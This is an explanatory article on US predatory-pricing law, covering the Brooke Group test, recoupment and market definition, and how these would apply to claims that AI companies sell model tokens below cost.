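# Predatory pricing under US antitrust law and the price of AI model tokens

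## Predatory pricing, section 2 of the Sherman Act, and how AI tokens are sold

Predatory pricing means charging less than cost to remove or discipline rivals, then raising prices. In the United States it can violate section 2 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute against monopolization. The same law would govern a claim that an artificial intelligence company sells its tokens too cheaply. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes, and AI companies bill for the use of their models by the token.

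A small example shows how predatory pricing is supposed to make money. Two firms make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit, and competition holds the price at $10. One of them cuts its price to $9 and sells a million units a month, losing $1 on each. After a year it has lost $12 million and its rival closes. The survivor then charges $12, which is $2 above the competitive price. Some buyers stop buying the product, so sales fall to 800,000 units a month and the extra profit is $1.6 million a month. At that rate the firm needs seven and a half months to recover its losses, before any interest. If a new seller arrives after four months and pushes the price back to $10, the firm has recovered only $6.4 million of its $12 million, and buyers have gained more from the year of low prices than they lost afterwards.

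Under the test the Supreme Court set in *Brooke Group* (1993), a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing must prove that the seller priced below an appropriate measure of its cost and that there is a dangerous probability the seller will recoup its losses.

### What section 2 requires

Section 1 of the Sherman Act deals with agreements between firms. Section 2 also reaches a firm acting alone, if it monopolizes a market or attempts to. Holding a monopoly and charging monopoly prices is lawful in itself; the offence lies in how the firm got or kept its power. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *SC Innovations, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2020), set out what a plaintiff has to show for each offence:

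| | Monopolization | Attempted monopolization |
|---|---|---|
| Market position | Monopoly power in a relevant market | A dangerous probability of achieving it |
| Conduct | Wilful acquisition or maintenance of that power | Predatory or anticompetitive conduct |
| Intent | No separate element | Specific intent to control prices or destroy competition |
| Harm | Antitrust injury | Antitrust injury |

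Monopoly power is the power to control prices or exclude competition. Section 2 also prohibits conspiracy to monopolize, which requires a combination of firms, an overt act and specific intent, according to lecture slides for Yale Law School (Collins, 2014). A plaintiff who sues while prices are still low will often have to allege attempted monopolization, because the seller may not yet have monopoly power.

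The offence of attempted monopolization under section 2 requires more than unfair conduct. In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993, reproduced on FindLaw), two distributors of a shock-absorbing polymer lost their supply to a competitor co-owned by the son of the manufacturer's president, and their business failed. A jury found a violation of section 2. The appeals court upheld the verdict, reasoning that jurors could infer both intent and a dangerous probability of monopoly from unfair conduct alone. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the plaintiffs also had to prove a relevant market and a realistic chance that the defendants would come to control it.

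In the Uber litigation, a court applied the elements of predatory pricing to claims much like those people make about AI. Sidecar, a ride-hailing company, launched its app in 2012 and won between 10% and 15% of the market in some cities. It alleged that Uber, funded by investors, set fares below what it paid its drivers, lost billions of dollars pursuing a "winner takes all" outcome, and began raising fares and its own commissions after Sidecar closed in December 2015. The court accepted the market definition and rejected Uber's objections on below-cost pricing, but it dismissed Sidecar's first amended complaint because Sidecar had not alleged that Uber could raise prices without the cooperation of Lyft, the one remaining rival. Sidecar then added allegations that Lyft was unable, not merely unwilling, to expand, and in May 2020 the District Court for the Northern District of California let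 the Sherman Act claims go forward. A judge takes the plaintiff's facts as true at that stage, so the ruling shows what a predation complaint against a loss-making technology company must contain but doesn't decide whether Uber did what Sidecar alleged.

### Who may sue, and for how much

The Clayton Act allows any person injured in "business or property" by an antitrust violation to sue for three times the damage. The Justice Department can also sue, even if it has suffered no loss. In *Spectrum Sports* the jury put the damage at $1,743,000. Trebling raised that to about $5.2 million, and the trial court added nearly $1 million in attorney's fees. The Supreme Court later reversed the section 2 judgment. Such large sums encourage private suits and are one reason judges worry about deterring honest price cuts.

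A private plaintiff must show antitrust injury, meaning a loss that results from the harm to competition that makes the conduct unlawful. The Supreme Court has said that the antitrust laws exist for "the protection of competition, not competitors". A firm that loses customers to a cheaper rival whose prices stay above cost has no claim for that loss, because buyers are getting a better deal.

The natural plaintiff in a predatory pricing case is a rival that the low prices weakened or drove out. Customers benefit at first and are injured only when the price rises above the competitive level. A token buyer who sued today over a low price would have trouble identifying a loss.

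### How companies sell tokens

Software developers usually buy tokens through an API, which lets their programs send requests to a model. The seller quotes one rate per million input tokens (the text the customer sends) and another per million output tokens (the text the model writes). Output normally costs more because the model produces it one token at a time. At illustrative rates of $3 for input and $15 for output, a request with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 7.5 cents. Output list prices for seven models in July 2026 ranged from $4.25 to $50 per million tokens, according to *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), by the investment research firm PitchBook. PitchBook warned that buyers can tell little about the cost of a finished task from the token price, because an AI agent may make many attempts and fail at some of them.

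Sellers commonly discount their list prices for cached input and batch requests. Cached input is text the system has already processed and stored, such as a long document that a customer asks about repeatedly. Batch requests are those the seller may run later, when its computers have spare capacity. Both discounts reflect lower computing costs, so the discounted price may carry the same margin as the list price.

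Consumers mostly get tokens through flat subscriptions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells plans from $20 to $200 a month that differ in how much computing a subscriber may use, according to *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026). *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Google cut its cheapest plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June 2026 and that Meta launched its first paid tiers at $7.99. Free access is also available, with tighter limits. Neither subscribers nor free users pay for each additional request, so a price per token has to be calculated by dividing revenue by use.

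Most AI providers have shifted their enterprise customers from flat fees to usage-based billing, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic*, after AI agents made heavy users expensive to serve. Microsoft moved its programming assistant GitHub Copilot to token billing on June 1, 2026, so the $19 monthly fee now buys $19 of token credit, according to Xu (许) in *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？*.

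Tokens also reach customers through resellers. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, offers partners' models alongside its own, and Poe, a service of the question-and-answer site Quora, gives subscribers a monthly budget of points to spend on models from many developers. A plaintiff would have to decide whose price to challenge, because what the developer charges the cloud company and what the cloud company charges the final customer are separate prices with different underlying costs.

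The economists at TSE infer from API rates that providers are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit. In their model, a profit-maximizing firm would charge heavy and light users differently, while a constant rate per token maximizes the total value that buyers and seller share. They base the inference on how prices are structured and use no cost data. In the same model, the efficient price of a token equals its marginal cost, the cost of processing one more, so a price close to that level is not evidence of predation.

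### Training, inference and three separate claims

An AI company pays for computing both to train a model and to run it. The cost of training is the same however many tokens the company later sells. The cost of running the model to answer requests, called inference, grows with every request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $1 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to run, and that the company charges $3 per million. After selling 500 trillion tokens, the company has earned $500 million more than it spent on inference, which covers half the cost of training. Whether it sold below cost depends on whether the legal measure of cost includes training.

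Commentators on AI prices often confuse losing money with selling a product below cost, and confuse both with unlawful pricing. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have both lost billions of dollars on computing, as Xu noted. A company can have such losses while making a profit on every token it sells, if training its next model costs more than those profits. A profitable company can also sell one product below cost and cover the loss with profits from another.

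Showing that a product sells below cost requires a price, a cost and a defined set of sales. One widely repeated figure lacks the cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran tasks on AI subscriptions and found usage worth up to 70 times the fee, according to GeekPark (极客公园) in *AI巨头的“Token补贴大战”，快打完了吗？* (2026). SemiAnalysis valued that usage at API list prices. On a $200 plan, that would be $14,000 of tokens, but if inference cost a tenth of the list price, the seller would spend $1,400. The seller would still lose $1,200 on that subscriber, but the result for the whole plan would depend on how many people use it so intensively.

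Even a proven sale below cost is lawful unless the other elements of a section 2 claim are also proven. Microsoft reportedly lost more than $20 a month on the average Copilot subscriber under the old flat fee. It then changed the billing, and customers' costs went up. The increase resembles recoupment after predatory pricing, but it may only have ended a subsidy and brought the price back up to cost. Recoupment requires a price above the competitive level. Wanting to take a rival's customers does not make a price cut illegal either. The Supreme Court has said that cutting prices to gain business "often is the very essence of competition". In June 2026 OpenAI was considering lower token prices in anticipation of similar cuts by Anthropic, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026).

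### Why the Robinson-Patman Act probably does not apply

A different statute, the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, restricts price discrimination, which means charging different buyers different prices. The Act applies to commodities but not services, and to purchases but not leases, as the FTC (Federal Trade Commission) explains in *Price Discrimination*. It therefore probably does not cover a steep discount that an AI company gives one large customer.

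Courts have drawn the line between commodities and services case by case. A New York federal court threw out a claim over long-distance telephone rates because telecommunications are intangible services, according to an FTC review of the case law. In *Advanced Office Systems, Inc. v. Accounting Systems Co., Inc.* (1977), the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina dismissed a claim about the printing and mailing of billing statements after the defendant argued that it was not selling commodities, even though the customers' clients received paper statements.

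Electricity is the best precedent for the other side. It comes from a distant plant, buyers pay by the metered unit, and the units are interchangeable. In *Town of Concord, Mass. v. Boston Edison Co.* (1988), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts held that electricity is a commodity. The Sixth Circuit later agreed in a dispute over rebates from Duke Energy, which vLex's *Sixth Circuit Uses Some Old Supreme Court Cases* summarizes. But the Massachusetts court relied on the fact that consumers want electricity for its physical properties. In *Rankin County Cablevision v. Pearl River Valley Water Supply District*, another federal court refused to extend the comparison to cable television and noted that at least one court had held that electricity is not a commodity.

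Tokens more closely resemble cable television and telephone calls, because the customer wants the information in the text and the seller does the work on its own machines. Software is a harder comparison because courts have struggled to classify it, as the legal primer *Price discrimination* observes, but an API customer does not even receive a copy of the program. A licence to use a product is also not a sale under the Act, according to a business law textbook from Lumen Learning. A court could still be persuaded by the similarity to metered power, but the precedents tend to weigh against it.

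### Lawsuits over AI prices so far

As of December 2026, there appear to be no US complaints or rulings about predatory pricing of tokens, although a filing that drew no press coverage could have gone unnoticed. The antitrust suits against AI companies concern other conduct.

One of them makes the opposite complaint, that prices were too high. In October 2025 ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, alleging that its exclusive contract to supply OpenAI with computing had restricted output and kept prices up. Their complaint, *Bryant et al. v. Microsoft Corporation* (Bathaee Dunne, 2025), alleges that OpenAI's token prices were 100 to 200 times those of competitors during a price war in February 2025, and that they fell by 80% once Microsoft let OpenAI buy computing from Google. Microsoft answered that the subscribers' injury was indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT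 subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). The judge later dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the case to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

Other subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026, over an alleged agreement to slow the development of AI. They argue that the slowdown would reduce the value of what they pay for, according to Huamani's (2026) *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. A suit over Claude's $100 and $200 plans does concern tokens, but it alleges consumer deception. The plaintiff says Anthropic delivered smaller allowances than it advertised, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accused of Misleading Users Over Soaring AI Costs in New Lawsuit*. A magistrate judge has let part of that case proceed, Law360 reported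 in *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*.

Only one of these disputes was brought by a competing AI developer, the most natural plaintiff for a predatory pricing claim. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, and JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* reports their allegation that OpenAI held 80% of the market for AI chatbots. They object that Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone on exclusive terms, and they do not allege that OpenAI charged too little. A federal judge in Texas allowed the case to continue without ruling on its merits, Scarcella reported for Reuters.

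## The two-part test the Supreme Court set in Brooke Group

Before 1993 a plaintiff could win a case over low prices without showing that buyers would later pay more. The best-known example is the Supreme Court's *Utah Pie Co. v. Continental Baking Co.* (1967). Utah Pie, a family bakery in Salt Lake City with 18 employees, began selling frozen dessert pies in late 1957. With a local plant, it undercut the national brands and held 66.5% of the city's market in 1958. Three much larger companies, Pet Milk, Continental Baking and Carnation, shipped in pies, mostly from California, and at times charged less in Salt Lake City than in places nearer their own plants. Over 44 months Utah Pie's price fell from $4.15 a dozen to $2.75. Its market share fell to 45.3%, but its sales grew every year and it remained profitable.

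Utah Pie sued under the Robinson-Patman Act, the statute on price discrimination, and a jury found in its favour. An appeals court threw the verdict out because it saw no likely injury to competition. The Supreme Court disagreed, citing sales below cost and evidence of hostile intent, including a spy whom Pet had sent into Utah Pie's plant. It said jurors could infer harm to competition from a "drastically declining price structure". It did not ask whether any of the three companies could later raise its prices. Justice Stewart dissented, arguing that "lower prices are the hallmark of intensified competition". He saw that competition in a market where Utah Pie had started with a two-thirds share and lost about a third of it while pies got cheaper.

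### Predation as an investment

Two decades later the Court began to ask whether predatory pricing could be profitable. In *Matsushita Elec. Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio* (1986), American television makers alleged that 21 companies had conspired for some 20 years to sell Japanese sets in the United States at artificially low prices, using monopoly profits from Japan to cover the losses. The Court treated those losses as an investment, which a rational seller would make only if it expected later monopoly profits to exceed what it gave up. The seller takes a certain loss for an uncertain gain, since high prices attract new sellers. It also has to recover its losses with interest, so the longer the low prices last, the longer the high prices must last afterwards. Its losses grow as it wins customers, because it loses money on each additional sale.

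After two decades, the alleged scheme had produced no monopoly. RCA and Zenith still had the largest shares of American television sales, about 40% between them. The Court took this as strong evidence that no conspiracy existed. It held that a plaintiff whose theory makes no economic sense needs more persuasive evidence than usual to get to trial. It also gave little weight to an expert study of the Japanese companies' losses, which relied on assumptions about their costs instead of actual cost data. The same objection would apply to outside estimates of what an AI company spends on inference. Four Justices dissented, arguing that the majority had decided factual questions that belonged to a jury.

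Later in 1986, in *Cargill v. Monfort of Colorado*, the Supreme Court distinguished predatory pricing from ordinary price competition. Monfort, the country's fifth-largest beef packer, sued to stop the second-largest from buying the third-largest. It feared that the merged company would pay more for cattle and charge less for beef until smaller packers failed. The Court held that profits lost to price cuts that stay at or above cost are not an antitrust injury. Monfort had not alleged below-cost pricing at trial. The federal government asked the Court to go further and bar competitors from challenging any merger on the ground that predatory pricing might follow. The Court refused because, although firms might use the practice only infrequently, there was "ample evidence suggesting that the practice does occur".

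### Liggett's generic cigarettes

In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court turned these ideas into a test that every plaintiff must meet. The dispute arose in the American cigarette market, which six manufacturers had dominated for decades. For years their list prices rose in step, twice a year, regardless of changes in costs or demand. Liggett, later renamed Brooke Group, had once sold more than 20% of the country's cigarettes, but by 1980 its share was little more than 2% and it was close to failure. That year it introduced generic cigarettes in plain black-and-white packets at a list price about 30% below that of branded cigarettes. By early 1984 generics had taken 4% of the market.

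Brown & Williamson, the third-largest manufacturer, suffered most. It sold 11.4% of branded cigarettes, but a fifth of the smokers who switched to Liggett's generics came from its brands. In June 1984 it announced its own black-and-white generic, with the same list price as Liggett's and larger rebates for wholesalers who placed big orders. Its top rebate was 30 cents a carton. Liggett offered 20 cents. Brown & Williamson then raised its rebate to 50 cents, and Liggett raised its own to 43. After three more increases, Brown & Williamson was offering 80 cents and Liggett 73, and Brown & Williamson had not yet sold any generic cigarettes. Over the next 18 months, its revenue on the new line fell short of its variable costs by about 30 cents a carton, for a total loss of almost $15 million.

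Liggett argued that Brown & Williamson's rebates would make Liggett raise its own prices. It did not claim that Brown & Williamson wanted to put it out of business. To keep its wholesalers, Liggett had to match the rebates and lose money. It could stop the losses only by raising its list price, which would narrow the gap between generic and branded cigarettes. Fewer smokers would then switch to generics, and Brown & Williamson would keep its high profits on branded cigarettes. Brown & Williamson's internal memoranda supported this theory, showing that the company wanted to "limit generic segment growth" and was ready to give up all of the $48.7 million it expected to earn on generics by the end of 1985.

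Liggett sued under the Robinson-Patman Act because the rebates favoured some wholesalers over others. At oral argument, its lawyer, the Harvard professor Phillip Areeda, conceded that it could not have used section 2 of the Sherman Act, which courts conventionally read as requiring a monopoly by a single firm. The defendant had 12% of the market, and nobody thought it was about to become a monopolist. The Robinson-Patman Act probably does not cover tokens, so a plaintiff would have trouble finding a statute that fits a claim that several AI companies would all end up charging high prices without any agreement between them.

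The trial lasted 115 days. The jury deliberated for nine more and awarded Liggett $49.6 million, which the trial court trebled to $148.8 million. The judge then set the verdict aside, finding that no reasonable jury could have concluded that the manufacturers had coordinated their generic prices. The appeals court affirmed and seemed to go further, reasoning that a firm could never rationally count on its fellow oligopolists to help it recover its losses from a price war.

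### Why Liggett lost in the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court upheld the judgment against Liggett by six votes to three, but it rejected the idea that recoupment through an oligopoly is impossible as a matter of law. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that a scheme that preserves a stable oligopoly can hurt buyers as much as one that creates a monopoly. He also accepted that a reasonable jury could find that Brown & Williamson intended the scheme, that it priced below cost for about 18 months, and that Liggett was unwilling to bear the losses because its parent company was trying to sell it. The claim failed because no evidence suggested that Brown & Williamson was likely to gain the power to raise generic prices above the competitive level.

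The majority first considered output, because prices above the competitive level reduce total sales. Sales of generics had grown. Generics gained about one percentage point of the cigarette market each year while Liggett was alone in the segment, and more than two a year after Brown & Williamson entered, rising from 4% in 1984 to more than 15% in 1989. Liggett could still have argued that they would have grown faster without the price war, but the only forecast in evidence didn't support this. Brown & Williamson had predicted in 1984 that generics would reach 10% of the market by 1988 if it stayed out, and they passed 12% with it in the segment. A plaintiff in a case about tokens would face the same difficulty if usage were still growing when prices rose, and would need evidence of how much people would have used at competitive prices.

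Liggett relied mainly on price evidence. From 1986 to 1989 the manufacturers raised the list prices of generic and branded cigarettes twice a year by similar amounts, and the discount on black-and-white generics shrank from about 38% to 27%. The majority replied that smokers did not pay list prices, because coupons, stickers and giveaways reduced the real price and wholesalers passed on part of their rebates. The comparison also left out "subgenerics", a new class of cigarettes that Liggett had pioneered in 1988 and that sold for half the branded price or less. With subgenerics included, the largest discount available from Liggett had grown from 38% to 52%. Evidence based only on API list prices would have a similar weakness, because cached input and batch requests are discounted.

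The majority's argument on this point is weaker than its argument on output. Areeda had told the Supreme Court that the price of generics, including subgenerics, rose 74% between Brown & Williamson's entry and the end of the evidence, while inflation was about 20%, costs were constant and demand for cigarettes was falling. The majority conceded that smokers may have paid more, but held that a price increase proves nothing by itself when output is also growing, because the product's popularity could explain both. It also relied on Liggett's own executives, who had denied under oath that the industry coordinated its prices. Areeda answered that businesspeople call a market "competitive" when there is a lot of rivalry, whereas economists mean that prices are close to cost.

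The majority then considered whether the manufacturers could have kept generic prices high, even if they had not yet done so. This would have required tacit coordination, in which companies watch one another's prices without making an agreement. Such coordination is easiest when the market is stable, the products are alike and there are few prices to watch. In 1984 demand was falling and every manufacturer had idle capacity. Generics came in several types, each with its own coupons and rebates that rivals could not easily observe. R.J. Reynolds, the second-largest company, wanted volume so that it could overtake Philip Morris, and in 1985 it refused to follow a price increase by Brown & Williamson. The rebates were supposed to signal to the other companies that Brown & Williamson was disciplining Liggett and did not want to expand, but nothing in the files of Reynolds or Philip Morris showed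 that they had noticed. Brown & Williamson had also offered its generics to a thousand wholesalers who had never stocked any, which suggested that it did want to expand. Even if the coordination had worked, most of the extra profit would have gone to Brown & Williamson's rivals.

Justice Stevens, in dissent, thought the majority had decided questions that belonged to the jury. The Robinson-Patman Act requires only a reasonable possibility of injury to competition, and he accused the majority of demanding proof that the scheme had succeeded. The list price of black-and-white generics rose 71% between the end of 1985 and June 1989, which took it above what branded cigarettes had cost when the price war ended. Liggett's economist had testified that promotions offset only a small part of the increases. The manufacturers had been raising prices together for 40 or 50 years. Stevens supposed that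 they could predict one another's behaviour better than a court could, and Brown & Williamson's executives had risked millions of dollars on being able to do so.

### The order of proof

In practice the two-part test gives a plaintiff three things to establish:

1. The price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's cost.
2. The losses were heavy and long enough that the target would probably give in, by closing or by raising its own prices.
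3. Prices would then probably rise above the competitive level by enough, and for long enough, to repay the seller's losses with interest.

The Supreme Court did not resolve the lower courts' disagreement over which measure of cost is appropriate. Both sides had accepted average variable cost, the measure Areeda and Donald Turner had proposed in 1975. The Court treated prices above cost as lawful even when they drive out a rival. Such a price usually means the seller is more efficient. Where it doesn't, the Court thought judges could not pick out the harmful cases without discouraging other firms from cutting prices.

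To decide whether the target would give in, a court looks at how deep the price cut was, how long it lasted, and how the two companies compare in financial strength, incentives and will to continue. To win the case, the plaintiff must show harm to buyers as well as the target's surrender.

The third step requires an estimate of what the predation cost and a close study of the market. The plaintiff must show a reasonable prospect of recoupment under the Robinson-Patman Act, or a dangerous probability of it under section 2. Proof of below-cost prices alone is not enough to show this, and neither is an expert's opinion that recoupment was likely if the facts do not support it. Liggett's economist based such an opinion on the rebates, the internal memoranda and the below-cost prices, and the Court held that it could not sustain the verdict.

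A judge may take these questions in a different order. Hemphill and Weiser, in *Beyond Brooke Group* (2018), note that courts can consider cost and recoupment in either sequence, and that a plaintiff can prove recoupment by showing that it was likely at the outset or that it later happened. Starting with recoupment can spare everyone an expensive argument about accounting. The Supreme Court named market conditions in which a judge may end the case without a trial:

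- The market has many competing sellers.
- New sellers can enter easily.
- The defendant lacks the spare capacity to serve its rivals' customers and cannot quickly build or buy more.

Capacity matters because a seller that runs out of cheap goods leaves the remaining customers to its rivals, who can keep charging a normal price. An AI company's capacity is its computing power, so a defendant that was already rationing its users would have a good argument under the third example. The Court gave these situations as examples and allowed the same result whenever the market or the plaintiff's evidence rules out a long period of prices above the competitive level.

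### Why the Court requires recoupment

Any rule on predatory pricing will lead courts to punish some honest price cuts and excuse some predatory ones. The Supreme Court worried far more about punishing honest cuts. Predators and firms that are competing hard both lower their prices, and a jury can mistake one for the other. If firms feared treble damages whenever they undercut a rival, many would keep their prices up and all their customers would pay more. The Court thought it would be ironic if antitrust suits "became a tool for keeping prices high".

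Failing to condemn real predation seemed less harmful. A predator that never recovers its losses has sold goods to the public below cost. Kennedy called unsuccessful predation "in general a boon to consumers", although he acknowledged that it may draw some buyers towards a product priced below its cost. He also repeated the line from *Matsushita* that predatory pricing schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful", but left out the statement in *Cargill* that there is ample evidence the practice occurs.

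Hemphill and Weiser find a gap in this reasoning. The fear of deterring price cuts justifies a rule that protects prices above cost, but the recoupment requirement matters only when a seller has already priced below cost in a market where it was unlikely to recover its losses and didn't. They ask what honest conduct courts would deter by punishing that seller. An ordinary competitor's price cut is profitable without a later price increase, and a rational company would not price below cost unless it expected to recover its losses. So whenever a defendant wins on recoupment alone, they argue, either the court has excused a predator or the defendant misjudged its chances of recovering its losses.

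A company might have an innocent reason to sell below cost, such as introducing a new product or expecting its costs to fall as it grows. AI companies could offer both explanations. Hemphill and Weiser argue that these strategies are also profitable later, so asking whether the seller will recover its losses does not cleanly distinguish them from predation. This argument somewhat underrates the requirement, because a plaintiff must show a later price above the competitive level, and a seller that recovers its early losses because its costs have fallen may never charge one.

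They see more sense in the requirement as protection against mistakes about cost. If a court wrongly finds that a price was below cost, it may catch the error by asking whether the seller could ever have profited from predation. Areeda offered the same justification to the Supreme Court, saying that proof of likely recoupment would make judges more comfortable concluding that predation was taking place. This argument has some force for tokens, because whether a price covers cost can depend on how accountants divide the cost of shared computers and whether they count training. On this view, though, evidence about cost and evidence about recoupment should inform each other. Clear documents showing a deliberate sale at a heavy loss would suggest that the seller expected to recoup, and should outweigh inconclusive expert evidence about the market. Judges can take that approach only to a limited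 extent, because the Court ruled that below-cost prices alone do not prove recoupment.

### The dispute over how common predation is

The claim that predation is rare came from a narrow range of sources. According to Hemphill and Weiser, *Matsushita* relied on Chicago School scholars, who tended to trust markets to correct themselves, including Robert Bork, Frank Easterbrook and John McGee. McGee had argued in 1958 that Standard Oil, the textbook predator, never engaged in predatory pricing. Christopher Leslie disputed this in 2012. By 2000, other economists had published theory and evidence that predation can be a rational strategy. Bork also argued Brown & Williamson's side in *Brooke Group*. Hemphill and Weiser note that below-cost pricing was already open to legal challenge, which presumably discouraged it. If so, its rarity is weak evidence of how often firms would try it under a more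 lenient rule.

In Brooke Group, the Supreme Court never heard an argument against the two-part test it set. Liggett had accepted the burden of proving both below-cost prices and a reasonable prospect of recoupment. Its lawyer, Phillip Areeda, would have found it awkward to contest either requirement, because his academic writing seemed to support both. The papers of Justice Blackmun, one of the dissenters, show how close the case was. After the oral argument, five Justices, including Kennedy, voted to reverse the judgment against Liggett. Kennedy and Chief Justice Rehnquist changed their votes within days. In a memorandum on Kennedy's draft, a law clerk described its grounds as "very narrow" and observed that neither side had contested the two requirements.

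Kates (1995), in *Recouping the Losses of Brooke Group*, urged the Court to drop the recoupment requirement, and lower courts to apply it loosely until then. He imagined an oligopoly in which one firm cuts its price by 30%, a larger rival responds by pricing below cost, and the first firm gives up and returns to its old price. All the firms then raise their prices together twice a year. He also argued that Congress passed the antitrust laws partly to protect small businesses, which gain nothing from a rule that excuses the sellers who ruin them. The statutes, especially the Robinson-Patman Act, give this historical argument some support, but the Supreme Court no longer reads them that way. In Kates's example the predator does recoup, so a plaintiff who could prove those facts would satisfy the third step, and his real complaint is that such facts are very hard to prove.

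As of November 2017, Hemphill and Weiser knew of no predatory pricing case since Brooke Group in 1993 that a plaintiff had won in a final judgment. They don't think this makes the claims hopeless, since very few antitrust cases of any kind reach a final judgment. Several predatory pricing suits had survived attempts to end them before trial, and others had probably settled on terms good for the plaintiffs. They advise plaintiffs to argue that the Court's scepticism applies only to cases like Brooke Group, which involved a small member of an oligopoly acting without an agreement. A monopolist keeps the later profits for itself and doesn't need to coordinate with anyone.

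### The test in later cases

Some appeals courts went further and held that *Brooke Group* did not bind them in cases against monopolists, as the Third Circuit did in a 2003 case against 3M. The Supreme Court's later decisions undercut that view. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber* (2007), as Hemphill and Weiser report, the Court applied the test under the Sherman Act to predatory bidding, which is predatory pricing by a buyer. The buyer overpays for an input so that its rivals cannot get enough of it, then pays less once they have gone. A plaintiff must show that overpaying made the buyer sell its own product at a loss and that the buyer would probably recover the money. A claim that an AI company had bid up the price of chips to keep competitors from getting enough of them would have to meet the same two requirements.

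In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Court again relied on the cost half of the test, in a dispute over the gap between a supplier's wholesale and retail prices. The Third Circuit acknowledged in 2012 that these decisions had overtaken its earlier view. Hemphill and Weiser consider the test well entrenched, though they note that the Court said in 2015 that it feels relatively free to revise its antitrust precedents as economic understanding changes.

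## Defining the market and testing for monopoly power

Plaintiffs usually challenge predatory pricing as attempted monopolization, according to Applied Antitrust's *Antitrust Law*, a set of course materials. Under *Spectrum Sports*, they must therefore prove a relevant market. An AI company's market share can depend heavily on how the plaintiff defines that market. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share at 54% of the market for AI coding in late 2025 but 40% of what businesses spent on models of all kinds.

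### The hypothetical-monopolist test

Economists and courts define a market by imagining that a single company controls every product in a proposed market. They ask whether that company could profitably impose a small but significant and lasting price increase, usually 5%. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many customers would leave, the proposed market is too narrow, so they add the closest substitute and repeat the test.

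The imaginary monopolist's profit margin determines how many sales it can lose before a price increase becomes unprofitable. Suppose a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $5 to produce. A 5% price increase raises the margin from $5 to $5.50, so the company gains unless it loses more than about 9% of its sales. If t is the price increase and m is the original margin, both as fractions of the original price, the break-even loss of sales is t / (t + m).

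The formula stops working when the price is below cost, which is what a predatory pricing plaintiff alleges. If a million of those tokens cost $11 to produce and sell for $10, the seller loses $1 on each million. Raising the price then makes the seller better off even if customers leave, because each lost sale reduces the loss. Any product would therefore pass the test, however narrowly it is defined. A court should instead start from a price that covers cost, so it may need some evidence on cost before it can define the market.

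Sidecar used this test in its complaint against Uber, as Magistrate Judge Spero recounted in *SC Innovations, Inc. v. Uber Techs., Inc.* (2020). It alleged that a monopolist of ride-hailing apps could raise fares or cut drivers' pay without losing too many people to taxis and other transport. It also pointed out that Uber had denied competing with taxis. Spero accepted the market as plausible. AI companies' statements to investors and regulators about their competitors could help a plaintiff in the same way.

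When defining a market, a court must consider how easily other sellers could start making the product as well as how customers behave, as Judge Beezer explained in *Rebel Oil Company, Inc. v. Atlantic Richfield Company* (1995). Rebel, which ran gasoline stations in Las Vegas, accused the much larger oil company ARCO of selling self-service gasoline below cost. Rebel wanted the market limited to self-service gasoline, where ARCO had 54% of sales. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, included full-service gasoline because stations could convert their full-service pumps to self-service at virtually no cost. ARCO's share of this wider market was 44%. The court considered it irrelevant that drivers might see the two as different products or that their prices differed.

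### Four candidate markets for tokens

The widest candidate market is all access to language models. It includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, the Chinese developers, and any cloud company that runs an open-weight model. A defendant would favour this market because its share would be smallest there. The parties would dispute whether to include the cheap open-weight and Chinese models. Roytburg reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026) that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp, a corporate spending platform, used any of these models. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, found in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* that they had no visible effect on how many businesses paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

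Low use does not prove that these models are outside the market. Customers may stay with American companies because the threat that they will leave keeps prices down. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described at a September 2026 conference an 80% price cut that made GPT-5.6 Luna cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. A defendant would cite that comparison as evidence of competition. Better evidence would be customers' records of how much work they moved to open-weight models when an American company raised its price or restricted use.

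A plaintiff would probably prefer a market for frontier-model APIs. This market would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and any other company if customers accept its best model for the same work, but it would exclude the next tier of models down. Roytburg reported that frontier models' share of usage on Ramp fell from about 53% in early August 2026 to 45% in September, as companies set cheaper models as the default for their employees. Frontier models lost about 15% of their share in roughly a month, which is more than the 9% loss in the example above. Token prices were falling at the time, so the figures don't show how many customers would leave because of a 5% increase, but they suggest that many tasks can move down a tier. A plaintiff would need to identify the tasks that can't, and show that sellers can charge more for them.

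The supply side helps that plaintiff somewhat. A company that sells only mid-tier models can run a frontier model on the same kind of computers, but it has to develop one first, which is much harder than converting a gasoline pump. A company that already has a frontier model is limited only by its computing capacity.

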